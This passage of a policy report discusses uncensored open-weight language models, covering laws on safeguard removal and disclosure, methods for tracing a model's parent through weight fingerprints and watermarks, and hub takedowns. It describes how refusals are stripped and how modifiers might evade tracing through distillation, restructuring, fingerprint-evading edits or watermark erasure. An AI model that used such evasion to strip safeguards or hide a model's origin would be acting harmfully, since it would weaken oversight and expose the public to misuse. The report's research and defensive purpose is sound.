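Weidmann objects to restrictions on principle. He regards AI models as tools for finding and processing information, much like search engines, and told NPR that a few large companies decide what is acceptable. He also argues that keeping unrestricted models from the public, but not from the powerful, would entrench the existing distribution of power. Others share part of this concern without opposing safeguards. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, examines how well AI models protect free expression.

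The objection is strongest when a refusal has nothing to do with safety. Some Chinese models refuse to write in favour of Tibetan independence, and removing that restriction restores lawful political speech. A law against removing "safeguards" in general would protect this censorship as well as refusals to explain how to make a nerve agent. Lawmakers can avoid this by naming the harmful subjects the law covers. Someone modifying a model might then keep the refusals on those subjects and remove the rest, although the usual methods do not cleanly separate the two.

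In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Heretic is source code, so an American ban on publishing it would face a serious constitutional challenge. It is less clear that the First Amendment protects weights, because people run them but cannot read them to learn what the author thinks. A law against supplying a model for a specific crime would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing either the code or the weights.

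Security researchers also need altered models. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter of NCITE suggested that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Much of the evidence about how easily safeguards come off comes from researchers who removed them, such as the University of Waterloo team that altered 21 models. A licence term against removing safety measures seems to apply to that team as much as to a criminal, although a company can choose not to enforce it against researchers.

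The British offence has exceptions that allow research. Besides the defence for preventing crime, the law lets the government authorise organisations to possess image generators for testing. This suits abuse imagery, which very few people have a good reason to handle. It would suit language models less well, because many small security firms and independent researchers alter them for ordinary work. A licensing scheme would favour large institutions that can handle the paperwork.

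A ban on publishing altered models would interfere much less with research than a ban on making or possessing them. Researchers can usually remove a model's refusals, run their tests and report the results without publishing the weights, and they can share the weights privately with colleagues who want to check the work. A publication ban would also be easier to enforce, because authorities can see uploads but not models on private computers. It could be limited to models found dangerous in a worst-case test, so that it would not affect most uncensored models or the people who use them for fiction or private conversation.

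## Disclosure duties and what they change

A disclosure duty interferes with research even less than a ban on publishing altered models, because everyone remains free to publish. Disclosure can slow the spread of models without safeguards only if it changes someone's decision, such as whether a developer releases a model or a hub hosts it. There is little evidence so far that it does. Current laws mostly cover large developers, and few developers of open-weight models publish detailed safety results.

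### What European law requires

According to LexBlog's summary, the EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including any evaluation results, and give information to companies that build the model into their own products. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission generally counts a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Training even an 8-billion-parameter model can take about seven times as many, so the threshold covers most well-known model families.

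Free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk, but their providers still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) sets out the conditions for the exemption. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The provider must not make money from it, for example by bundling it with a paid support contract. The weights, the architecture and instructions for use must all be public.

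A licence that restricts very large users does not meet the licence condition. Llama 4 probably does not qualify, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta. Apache 2.0 and MIT licences meet the condition. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face had permissive licences of this kind.

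The Commission's guidelines also allow proportionate licence terms against uses that seriously threaten public safety. A developer can therefore forbid using its model for weapons and probably keep the exemption. A ban on removing safeguards is less likely to be acceptable, because the licence must allow modification.

The exemption removes the duty to document evaluations, which would be the most useful one here. The training-data summary is a poor substitute because it is mainly for copyright holders. According to Slaughter and May, it must appear on every public channel that distributes the model, so people can find it on a hub. It also describes how the provider detected and removed illegal content, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains. But most virology papers are legal, so the provider need not disclose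 in this part of the summary whether it filtered them out.

Providers of models with systemic risk also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Those that follow the code of practice also send it a safety framework and a report on each model. Providers submit all of these through a confidential channel, so hubs and customers cannot rely on seeing them.

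The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Some went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor taken part in informal talks about compliance (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). So a year after the duty to publish a summary began, many companies had not met it, although older models have until August 2027. The AI Office also has limited capacity to follow up, with only 36 staff in its evaluation unit when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

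### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report when they release such a model, and to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and, every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. Violations can cost them up to $1 million each, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

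New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's version shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and lets the regulator add reporting requirements. The amendments dropped a requirement for yearly independent audits and a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also dropped a clause that covered models distilled from a frontier model. That clause could have extended the law to open-weight models trained with too little computation to be covered otherwise. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

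Probably few open-weight models reach the American threshold. At six operations per parameter for each token, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters, all used for every token, to reach it. The largest open-weight models generally use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. A company such as OpenAI can therefore fall under these laws because of its closed models without having to report on a smaller open-weight one. New York will publish a list of the large developers that register, which should show whether any leading Chinese developers do.

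The definition of an incident also fits open-weight models badly. It includes unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, but nobody needs authorisation to download public weights. If someone removes a model's safeguards, the developer does not have to report it unless serious harm follows, and may never hear about that harm.

Another Californian law, AB 2013, comes closer to covering people who modify models. It requires anyone who trains or substantially modifies a generative AI system available to Californians, free or paid, to publish a summary of the training data. Fine-tuning counts as substantial modification, according to Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*. As in Europe, though, the summary would reveal little about an uncensored model if the person who modified it used almost no data.

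| Duty | Who must disclose | Who receives the information | Open-weight models covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Providers of general-purpose models | Authorities and companies that build on the model | Those that carry systemic risk or fail the exemption's conditions | Enforceable since August |
| EU training-data summary | Providers of general-purpose models | The public | All above the threshold | Enforceable since August; older models have until August 2027 |
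| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The public and the state | Probably few | In force |
| RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The public and the state | Probably few | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| AB 2013 | Anyone who trains or substantially modifies a generative system | The public | Most, including altered ones in principle | In force; xAI sued in December 2025 |

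### How much developers report

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those had results at or before launch (The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*). Results that arrive after an open-weight model's launch cannot inform the decision to publish its weights.

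The 3.6% needs careful reading because, as Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) notes, SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship model's results to its smaller versions. A company that tested one model and released it in eight sizes would score one out of eight. The review also included closed models and gave no comparable figure for American developers. The companies may have run tests without publishing them.

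Western developers of open-weight models also leave large gaps in their technical reports. Casper and colleagues read the reports for ten of the most-downloaded open-weight families of 2025, five of them from American companies. Six reports mentioned removing unsafe training data, some in only a sentence or two. Only the gpt-oss report covered tests of altered versions of the model, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or ways to trace it later.

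Most popular models have some safety documentation. Chae and colleagues examined 500 models and found that 99.6% had a model card, the page that describes a model on a hub, and 75.2% had safety-related fields. But many of these fields contain only a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" and don't describe how anyone tested it or when its safeguards fail. A regulator that counted completed safety fields would overestimate how much developers disclose.

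### How disclosure could change decisions

Disclosure can expose an untested release, because a required report with no results is easy to notice. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for not making clear whether it had safety-tested V3.2, although the article considered the model unlikely to be dangerous. Open weights also make reports easier to check. Tse and colleagues point out that outside researchers can compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour, which is harder when they have only API access. For most models, however, this check can begin only after the weights are public, so at best it makes the developer more careful next time.

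Companies and hubs could also refuse models that have no published safety tests, but there is little sign that companies do. Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a model's downloads and the amount of safety-related documentation on its card. The evidence is imperfect because they counted keywords and looked only at the top 500 models, and poorly documented models may not have become popular enough to be included. Still, a model can become very popular with almost no safety documentation. A hub's refusal would have a wider effect than a single company's, but none of the laws above requires hubs to demand test results before hosting a model.

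Disclosure is more promising as an early warning, even though most of the warnings would come from closed models. If a company reported in January that its closed model could carry out a new kind of cyberattack, AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months suggests that an open-weight model would match it between May and August. Officials could use that time to arrange tests of the next open-weight releases. The warning depends on honest reporting, and SB 53 does not require outside evaluation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because regulators could later use the written record against them. The argument is weaker for a company that expects nobody to check. These laws are too new for anyone to know whether officials will act on the reports.

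Evidence on reputational pressure is mixed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores major AI companies' transparency out of 100, gave the open developers IBM and AI21 Labs an average of 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, yet they are among the most influential developers of open-weight models. The average for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, which may be partly because the index added new questions and companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

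Five large American companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored in the middle of the index. Its creators infer that these companies want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one. If so, publicity may raise the worst performers to an ordinary level without producing the detailed tests that a release decision needs. It may not even raise DeepSeek to that level. Months after the criticism of V3.2, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had published dangerous-capability tests of a frontier text model covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

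Publishing detailed results also carries a risk, because a report that a model is unusually good at biology may help an attacker choose which model to download. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the full results to a regulator and publishing a summary, but then customers and hubs get less information.

### People who will not file reports

The main objection to a reporting duty is that someone who builds a model for fraud or malware will not report it, so the duty would mostly burden honest modifiers.

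Supporters of disclosure can reply that these people depend on others who must comply. Few can train a capable model from scratch, so most need an original developer's weights, and many also rely on a model hub or a paid service.

Requiring original developers to disclose more slows the spread of models without safeguards only if it leads them to delay or change a model. If EleutherAI had published a fuller report on GPT-J-6B, for example, the same weights would still have been available to the seller of WormGPT. But a developer that had to publish the results of a worst-case test might hold back a model that did badly, and then nobody could build on it.

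The reply is weak when applied to hubs under current European law, because whoever uploads a model is responsible for documenting it. A law could instead require large hubs to collect a short form with each upload, naming the parent model and describing the changes. The uploader could lie, but a false form would give the hub a reason to remove the model without judging whether it was dangerous.

Paid services are the easiest for regulators to reach because they have customers and take payments. Since August 2026, European rules have required companies to tell users when they are talking to a machine, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. A further duty to name the underlying model would cover services such as Muah.AI, which renamed its Dolphin models.

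### Labels that help monitors and users

Many modifiers already voluntarily disclose the most important fact, that they removed a model's safeguards. They put "uncensored" or "abliterated" in the model's name because people search for those words. The same words let monitors such as 10a Labs find and count the models.

A mandatory label could make these models easier to find for both groups. If labelled models faced no restrictions, most modifiers would have little reason to hide, since the label brings them users. If hubs removed labelled models or hid them from search results, modifiers would have a strong reason to drop the label or replace it with a code word. None of the laws above requires such a label, so there is no direct evidence of how modifiers would respond.

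Concealment would also distort the figures. Suppose 80 of 100 uncensored models carry a recognisable label, and half of those 80 drop it after a new rule. A keyword search would then find only 40, and the rule would seem to have halved the supply even though all 100 were still online. Lin and colleagues' method, which also used parent models and training data, would be less affected, but it depends on model pages that modifiers can leave blank.

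Modifiers who hid the label would still lose some of their audience. Casual users who search for "uncensored" would no longer find the model, though forum members could share its new name. The rule could therefore reach fewer beginners with these models but make experienced users harder to monitor. That might be worthwhile for fraud and harassment. For the few most capable models, no longer knowing who publishes them could be worse than leaving the label in place.

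A duty to name the parent model and describe the changes would give modifiers less reason to hide than a duty to declare a model unsafe, because the first duty would apply equally to a hospital's medical model and an uncensored one. Hubs should also avoid removing models because of the label alone. If they removed only models that failed a test or came with false information, modifiers would risk less by labelling their models honestly.

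### Signs that a duty produces only paper

A developer can file every required report and still make the same decisions as before. An early sign of this is safety results that regularly appear after the weights, since the developer probably did not need them to decide whether to release the model. SemiAnalysis found safety results for 31 Chinese releases, and in 22 of those cases the results appeared after the weights.

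A report's content is another clue. If a report on an open-weight model covers only the original version, it omits the altered versions that misusers are likely to run. If reports on models with very different abilities are nearly identical, that suggests someone copied the last report. A regulator should also save each version of a developer's safety framework, since the developer could loosen a threshold shortly before a model would have crossed it. *Silent Revision* (2026) is about measuring such undisclosed changes.

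The regulator's own records can show the same problem. If officials receive hundreds of reports but never ask a follow-up question, order a test or challenge a result, developers will learn that nobody uses the reports. The AI Office has at least begun to ask questions. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that civil-society groups also want it to use its penalties early.

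The most direct test of a disclosure duty is to ask each developer which releases it delayed, restricted or cancelled because of a reported result. Z.AI's decision to release GLM-5.3's weights only after the safety evaluations is the kind to look for, though no disclosure law is known to have prompted it. If no developer could name an example after several years, the duty would probably be having little effect, unless every model had been safe enough to release as planned. An independent laboratory could check whether the models were safe enough by testing altered versions of a sample of them.

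## Tracing a model to its origin

Someone who modifies a model can omit the parent model's name from its page or give a false one, but ordinary retraining changes the weights too little to hide their origin. Investigators can therefore often identify the parent even when the uploader conceals it. They need other evidence to establish whether anyone removed the model's safeguards, and further evidence to identify who did. Tracing has so far shown no sign of slowing the spread of uncensored models, mainly because few hubs or authorities act on the results.

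### Model pages, hashes and signatures

On Hugging Face, an uploader can name the parent model on the new model's page, but this is an unverified claim. Cisco, a seller of network and security equipment, warns that uploaders can fake documentation, delete details or present a modified copy as a model they trained from scratch. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites Llama3-V, whose makers claimed it as their own work although it reused an existing public model. People who publish uncensored models probably lie about the parent less often, since "Llama" or "Qwen" in the name attracts users.

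A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, and changing a single weight produces a different hash. A hub can use hashes to catch someone who re-uploads an unchanged copy of a deleted file. But a repackager who compresses the model changes its hash, so a list of banned hashes would miss most of the copies that people run at home.

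A developer can also sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the original. A missing signature proves very little, because most modifiers don't sign anything. A hub could ask modifiers to sign a statement naming the parent model, which would tie each statement to a key, but they could still sign false statements.

### Fingerprints from behaviour

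An investigator who can only send prompts to a model can compare its answers with those of known models. Some methods rely on habits of style in ordinary text, and others use prompts designed to draw out distinctive answers. A third group uses the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token. These methods suit paid services, which do not give customers the weights.

These methods also make serious mistakes. Wang and colleagues tried two of them on 55 pairs of models. One gave a perfect similarity score of 1 to Llama 2 and OPT-6.7B, which Meta trained separately. The other gave Llama 2 and Alibaba's unrelated Qwen2.5-7B a score of 0.997, but gave Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model descended from it, only 0.84. A service's operator can also cause errors by changing the hidden instructions that accompany each prompt.

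Two models may also behave alike because they learned from similar material. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built on Qwen weights, some on Llama weights and some on its own. The study compared each one with a catalogue of 1,159 models and identified the 100 that behaved most like it. Qwen models made up 14.9% of the catalogue. They made up 28.1% of the most similar models for the Nemotron models built on Qwen, 20.4% for those with NVIDIA's own weights and 3.9% for those built on Llama.

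The last figure is above 14.9% even though these models contain no Qwen weights. The excess disappeared when the team compared weights, using a different catalogue. Qwen's share was then 11.9%, almost the same as its 12.0% share of that catalogue. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training text, which might explain the similar behaviour, but Chang and colleagues caution that chance or differences between the catalogues could also explain it.

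### Fingerprints from the weights

An investigator who has the weights of both models can compare them directly. Each layer of a language model has an attention mechanism, which determines how much each token draws on the others. It uses four large tables of weights, called the query, key, value and output matrices. Someone could easily defeat a number-by-number comparison of these tables by doubling every number in the query matrix and halving every number in the key matrix. The model would behave exactly as before.

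Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in their method, GhostSpec, by multiplying the matrices together in pairs. If someone doubles the query matrix Q and halves the key matrix K, their product stays the same, because (2Q)(K/2)ᵀ = QKᵀ. It also stays the same if someone rotates both matrices. GhostSpec then computes the singular values of each product, which are the amounts by which it stretches an input in different directions. The method keeps the largest values, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and calculates the mean squared difference between the two models' values, layer by layer. If the models have different numbers of layers, an algorithm finds the best way to pair the layers and adds a penalty for each one it skips.

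Fine-tuning leaves this fingerprint largely intact because it mostly affects the small singular values, while the largest ones reflect what a model learned in its original training. In a preliminary test, the average difference between Llama 2 and four fine-tuned descendants was 0.0002, compared with 0.0183 for unrelated models.

GhostSpec made one mistake on the 55 pairs, giving it an F1 score of 0.987, a measure that combines missed relatives and false matches. The team chose the cut-off that gave the best result on these same pairs, so the method would probably do worse on new ones. In a separate comparison, Llama-2-13b and Qwen1.5-14b, which come from different companies, scored 0.78, not much lower than the 0.87 for Qwen2.5-14b and its own coding version. In the same comparison, Huawei's Pangu-Pro-MoE scored 0.93 with Qwen2.5-14b. Huawei has denied building it on another company's model,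 and Wang and colleagues say that confirming a connection would take further evidence.

Another method, AWM, separates related from unrelated models by a much wider margin. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, describe three steps:

1. AWM takes the tokens that both models have in their vocabularies and compares the lists of numbers that represent them. It looks for the rearrangement that makes the two sets of lists most alike, which undoes any attempt to disguise a model by shuffling its weights or flipping their signs.
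2. It applies this rearrangement to the query and key matrices of each layer and compares them using centred kernel alignment. For a matrix X, this technique first computes XXᵀ, a table of how similar each row is to every other row, and then compares the two models' tables. Rotating the matrix makes no difference, because for any rotation U, (XU)(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.
3. It averages the results over all layers to give a similarity score, which is close to 0% for unrelated models and 100% for identical ones.

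The team tested AWM on 60 pairs of parent and derived models and 90 unrelated pairs, and it separated the two groups perfectly. No unrelated pair had a similarity score above 1.5%, while 16 models derived from Llama 2 all scored above 96%. Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, still scored 135 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair. The weakest match was a model of about 1 billion parameters, made by cutting down the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It scored 12 standard deviations above that average, a similarity of only about 4%. Each comparison takes less than 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

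AWM can detect that two models share a parent, but it misses looser relationships. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) found that AWM could not distinguish pairs of different-sized models from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, from pairs of unrelated models. The paper's own method, which tracks how the overall magnitude of the weights changes from layer to layer, separated the two kinds of pairs much better. It could help link an upload to a developer when the exact parent is missing from the investigator's database.

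### Distillation, restructuring and deliberate evasion

Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit combines five measurements of the weights into one score. The measurements include the relations between token representations, the small normalisation layers that fine-tuning barely changes, and a direct comparison of a sample of weights. A score above 0.70 counts as a match. Cisco tested the tool on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models and reported 4 errors, an accuracy of 96%.

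The tool's four errors all involved extreme changes to a model. Someone had either distilled a 12-layer model into a 4-layer one half as wide, or rebuilt a model's vocabulary for a specialised field. All four appear to be derived models that the tool failed to recognise, which would mean it found 51 of 55 relatives (93%) and raised no false alarms. Cisco regards such cases as a fundamental limit of comparing weights in pairs.

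Distillation weakens tracing because the new model learns from the older one's answers without copying its weights, so there may be nothing to match. Major changes to a model's structure can also remove or scramble the parts that a tracing method compares, such as the layers or the shared vocabulary.

These failures are less serious for today's uncensored models than they appear. Most people who modify models make small changes, and most who repackage them only compress them. Cisco's tool recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or compressed copy in its test. Distilling a model takes far more work than removing its refusals, but a group that wanted to hide the origin of a very capable model might still think distillation was worth the effort.

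There is less evidence on people who deliberately try to avoid detection. Wang and colleagues trained a small Llama model to change its own fingerprint, and found it hard to do without damaging its abilities. But *Independence Tests for Language Models* describes ways to alter a derived model so that it evades HuRef, an earlier weight fingerprint. In some settings, the paper's tests also give an exact p-value, the probability that two separately trained models would look at least this similar by chance. A court could interpret a p-value more easily than a similarity score of 0.78.

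### Watermarks placed in the weights

A watermark can give stronger evidence than a fingerprint because someone added it deliberately and holds the secret key that reveals it. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) presents a watermark for models that pass through several hands, designed so that each contributor can add a mark without erasing the earlier ones.

The contributor's key selects groups of weights scattered through the model and assigns each weight a plus or minus sign. The program multiplies each weight by its sign and adds up the results for the group. A positive total stands for 1 and a negative total for 0. If a total has the wrong sign or is too close to zero, the program adjusts the group's weights slightly until the total has the right sign and is far enough from zero. The full mark consists of 32 bits, repeated in many parts of the model. Later training moves individual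 weights up and down, but these changes largely cancel out in the total, so its sign usually stays the same. To read the mark, the key holder computes the totals again.

The team tested LineageMark on three models from the OPT family with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Every mark kept all its bits through three rounds of ordinary retraining. After compression to 4 bits per weight, which is common for models that people run at home, each mark kept about 91% of its bits. The lowest figure was 78%, after retraining that changed the weights unusually fast.

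Zhang and colleagues accept a claim if at least 75% of the bits match, or 24 of 32. One of 200 attempts with invalid keys passed. Guessing would get 24 or more bits right about 0.35% of the time, so a hub that tried 1,000 keys on an unmarked model should expect three or four false matches. A longer mark would reduce this risk, and the team embedded one of 512 bits.

Someone who removes safeguards anonymously has no reason to add a watermark. The original developer could add one before release, although a fingerprint can already identify the original model without one. A watermark would be more useful while a developer is sharing weights with a few vetted partners before publication, because the developer could put a different mark in each partner's copy and use it to trace a leak. Once the weights are public, everyone downloads the same file, so a watermark can't distinguish one downloader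 from another.

Developers can also watermark a model by training it to give a secret reply to a secret prompt. They can then check a paid service they suspect of running the model, without seeing its weights. Zeng and colleagues consider such marks unreliable after heavy retraining, and the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists MEraser, a method for erasing them.

| Evidence | What the investigator needs | Results in tests | Main weakness |
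|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage stated on a model's page | The page | None | The uploader can lie or leave it blank |
| Hash or signature | The file, and the original's hash or public key | Practically certain for identical files | Any change to the file breaks the match |
| Behavioural fingerprint | Answers or token probabilities | F1 of 0.92 to 0.93 on 55 pairs | Unrelated models can behave alike |
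| Weight fingerprint | Both sets of weights | AWM: no errors in 150 pairs; Model Provenance Kit: 4 in 111 | Distillation and major restructuring |
| Watermark in the weights | The weights and the secret key | LineageMark: 1 of 200 invalid keys accepted | Someone must add it beforehand |

### Why ancestry does not reveal removed safeguards

Weight fingerprints rely on features that survive retraining, so they are poorly suited to detecting the small change that removes a model's refusals. The AWM tests include an uncensored Dolphin model built on Mistral-7B. It scored 355.23 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair, exactly the same as another Mistral-7B descendant made with a common method for training a model on people's preferences. The chat version of Llama 2, which Meta trained to refuse harmful requests, and another developer's finance model both scored 99.93%.

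To find out whether a model still has its safeguards, a tester has to run it and count its refusals. The tester should also run the parent model, because a low count may mean that the original never had safeguards. Weight analysis may eventually help. Chen and colleagues also compare the directions in which weights have shifted, which can distinguish descendants of one model by training method and amount of data. Researchers might learn to recognise the changes that a program such as Heretic typically makes. A refusal test would still be necessary, because the same kind of edit can affect one model much more than another.

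Neither test identifies the person who modified the model. Two people who run the same program on the same model can get nearly identical weights, and the name on the model's page may belong to a repackager who only compressed the file. Investigators have to identify the modifier from account records, payment details or public statements. Chang and colleagues therefore treat who released a model as a separate question from where its weights came from.

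### Scanning a whole hub

A hub that wanted to find uncensored models automatically would need to check both a model's fingerprint and whether it refuses harmful requests. Fingerprints alone would match a hospital's medical model to its parent just as readily as they would match an uncensored model to its parent. Suppose the hub has 2 million repositories, roughly the number on Hugging Face, and 12,000 of them contain uncensored models. Suppose the scan detects 96% of these and wrongly flags 1% of everything else.

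The scan would correctly flag about 11,500 uncensored repositories and miss 480. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 1,988,000, or about 19,900. Only 37% of the flags would therefore be right, despite the scan's low error rates, because harmless repositories outnumber uncensored ones by 166 to 1.

Detecting more uncensored models would barely increase the share of flags that are correct. If the scan found every uncensored model but still had a false-alarm rate of 1%, 38% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share to 85%.

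Published tests are too small to show that any method achieves such a rate. AWM had no false alarms in 90 unrelated pairs, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 unrelated pairs with no errors. The 90 pairs also came from only 20 models, so they provide less information than 90 independent pairs would.

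A real scan would have to compare each upload with many possible parent models. The database that comes with Cisco's tool covers about 150 base models. If each comparison had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, about 1.5% of unrelated uploads would match at least one base model.

A hub can remove many false flags by testing flagged models again. Suppose a second test confirmed 95% of the flags on uncensored models and 5% of those on harmless ones. About 10,900 correct flags and 1,000 false ones would remain, so 92% would be correct. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. A model tuned to write crime fiction might look uncensored in both, so a person should review each flag before the hub acts on it.

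Scans of model hubs cannot find a model that someone downloads, alters and runs without uploading it again. Paid services also keep their weights private, so their models can be traced only by behavioural methods, which are less reliable.

A hub can test its scanner by uploading altered models under misleading names and counting how many the scanner catches. It should also track how many popular uploads match no known parent. If that number rises when few developers are releasing new models, people who modify models have probably found a way to avoid the scan.

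### Marks in a model's output

An investigator with only a suspicious text can look for a watermark in the words. In one well-known scheme, before generating each token, the program that runs the model uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary randomly into "green" and "red" halves. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. In an unmarked text of 200 tokens, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of about 7. If 140 are green, the count is 5.7 standard deviations above the expected number, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts. Short texts give much weaker evidence, and rewriting the text can remove the watermark.

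The EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible. This duty has applied to new systems since August 2026, and the Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover it. The mark must show that the content is artificial but need not identify the model.

A company with a closed model can enforce such marking because it controls the program that chooses each token. The green-token scheme is part of that program, not of the weights, so anyone who holds the weights can run them with different software that produces unmarked text. A developer can instead train the model itself to prefer green tokens, but a modifier may be able to train that preference away, as with refusals.

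The marking rule therefore helps people recognise the output of services that comply with it. It does little against someone who runs an uncensored model at home to write phishing e-mails, and the absence of a mark is not evidence that a person wrote the text.

### How the origin of Cursor's model became known

In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, released a coding model called Composer 2. Anysphere did not mention in its announcement that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reports that within hours a developer called Fynn found an internal model name beginning with "kimi-k2p5-rl" in an API response. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees who examined the model.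 Both may have contributed, but the model name is the only specific evidence in either account.

Anysphere quickly confirmed the connection. One of its vice presidents, Lee Robinson, said about a quarter of the computation behind the final model went into the Kimi base and the rest into Anysphere's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss". Moonshot said Anysphere had used the model under an authorised commercial arrangement, so the dispute was about disclosure rather than copying.

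Customers could use Composer 2 only through Anysphere's products, so outsiders had no weights to fingerprint. They learned that it was built on Kimi because the company left a revealing name in its software, which a more careful company would have removed. The case is therefore weak evidence that outsiders can identify the model behind a paid service. The discovery also did not show whether Anysphere had changed Kimi's safeguards.

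Anysphere still used the same Kimi model as the base for Composer 2.5 in May (The Indian Express, *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, 2026). By November, however, it had told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*. The committees had spent months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models, and their investigation probably influenced Anysphere more than the discovery did.

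### What a match makes possible

A hub could use fingerprints to identify a model's missing parent and list it on the model's page, marked as the hub's own finding. This would let the hub group an original with its copies and give regulators more meaningful download counts. If the hub decided to remove an uncensored model, it could search for compressed versions that a hash would miss. The hub should treat a match only as a reason to test whether the model refuses harmful requests, because most descendants of any popular model are harmless.

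A developer can use a match to support a licence claim. If Meta wanted to enforce its ban on removing Llama's safeguards, a high AWM score would be good evidence that an altered model came from Llama, and a refusal test could show what had changed. Cisco's own standard requires more than a high score, namely official documentation, a check of the model files or an authoritative third-party analysis. A match helps little with such a claim when the parent model has a permissive licence.

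Police might find a model on a seized computer. If its hash matches a file on a hub, the hub's records may show which account uploaded it and when. If the hash matches nothing, investigators can still use a fingerprint to identify the parent model. They could then ask the parent's developer what the model is capable of, and test whether the seized copy gives harmful help that the original refuses. A regulator could also learn from matches across many cases which models criminals use. All of this requires the weights, which a suspect who used a paid service will not have.

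## Taking models down from hosting sites

A hub can delete an uncensored model, but other copies usually remain. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Deletion still makes a model harder to find, especially for people who won't search for long. It works best when a hub removes every copy at once and other hubs do the same. Hugging Face has mostly removed models one at a time, after complaints.

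### The choices open to a hub

| Measure | What changes for users | How people can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the model | Nothing | Not needed |
| Label it | They see a warning | They ignore it |
| Hide it from search | They need a direct link | Forums share the link |
| Require a log-in or identity check | The hub knows who downloaded it | One person downloads it and republishes it elsewhere |
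| Remove the repository | The page and files disappear | They use another copy |
| Ban the account | All its uploads disappear | The owner opens a new account |
| Block re-uploads | Known copies cannot return | Someone changes the file or picks another hub |

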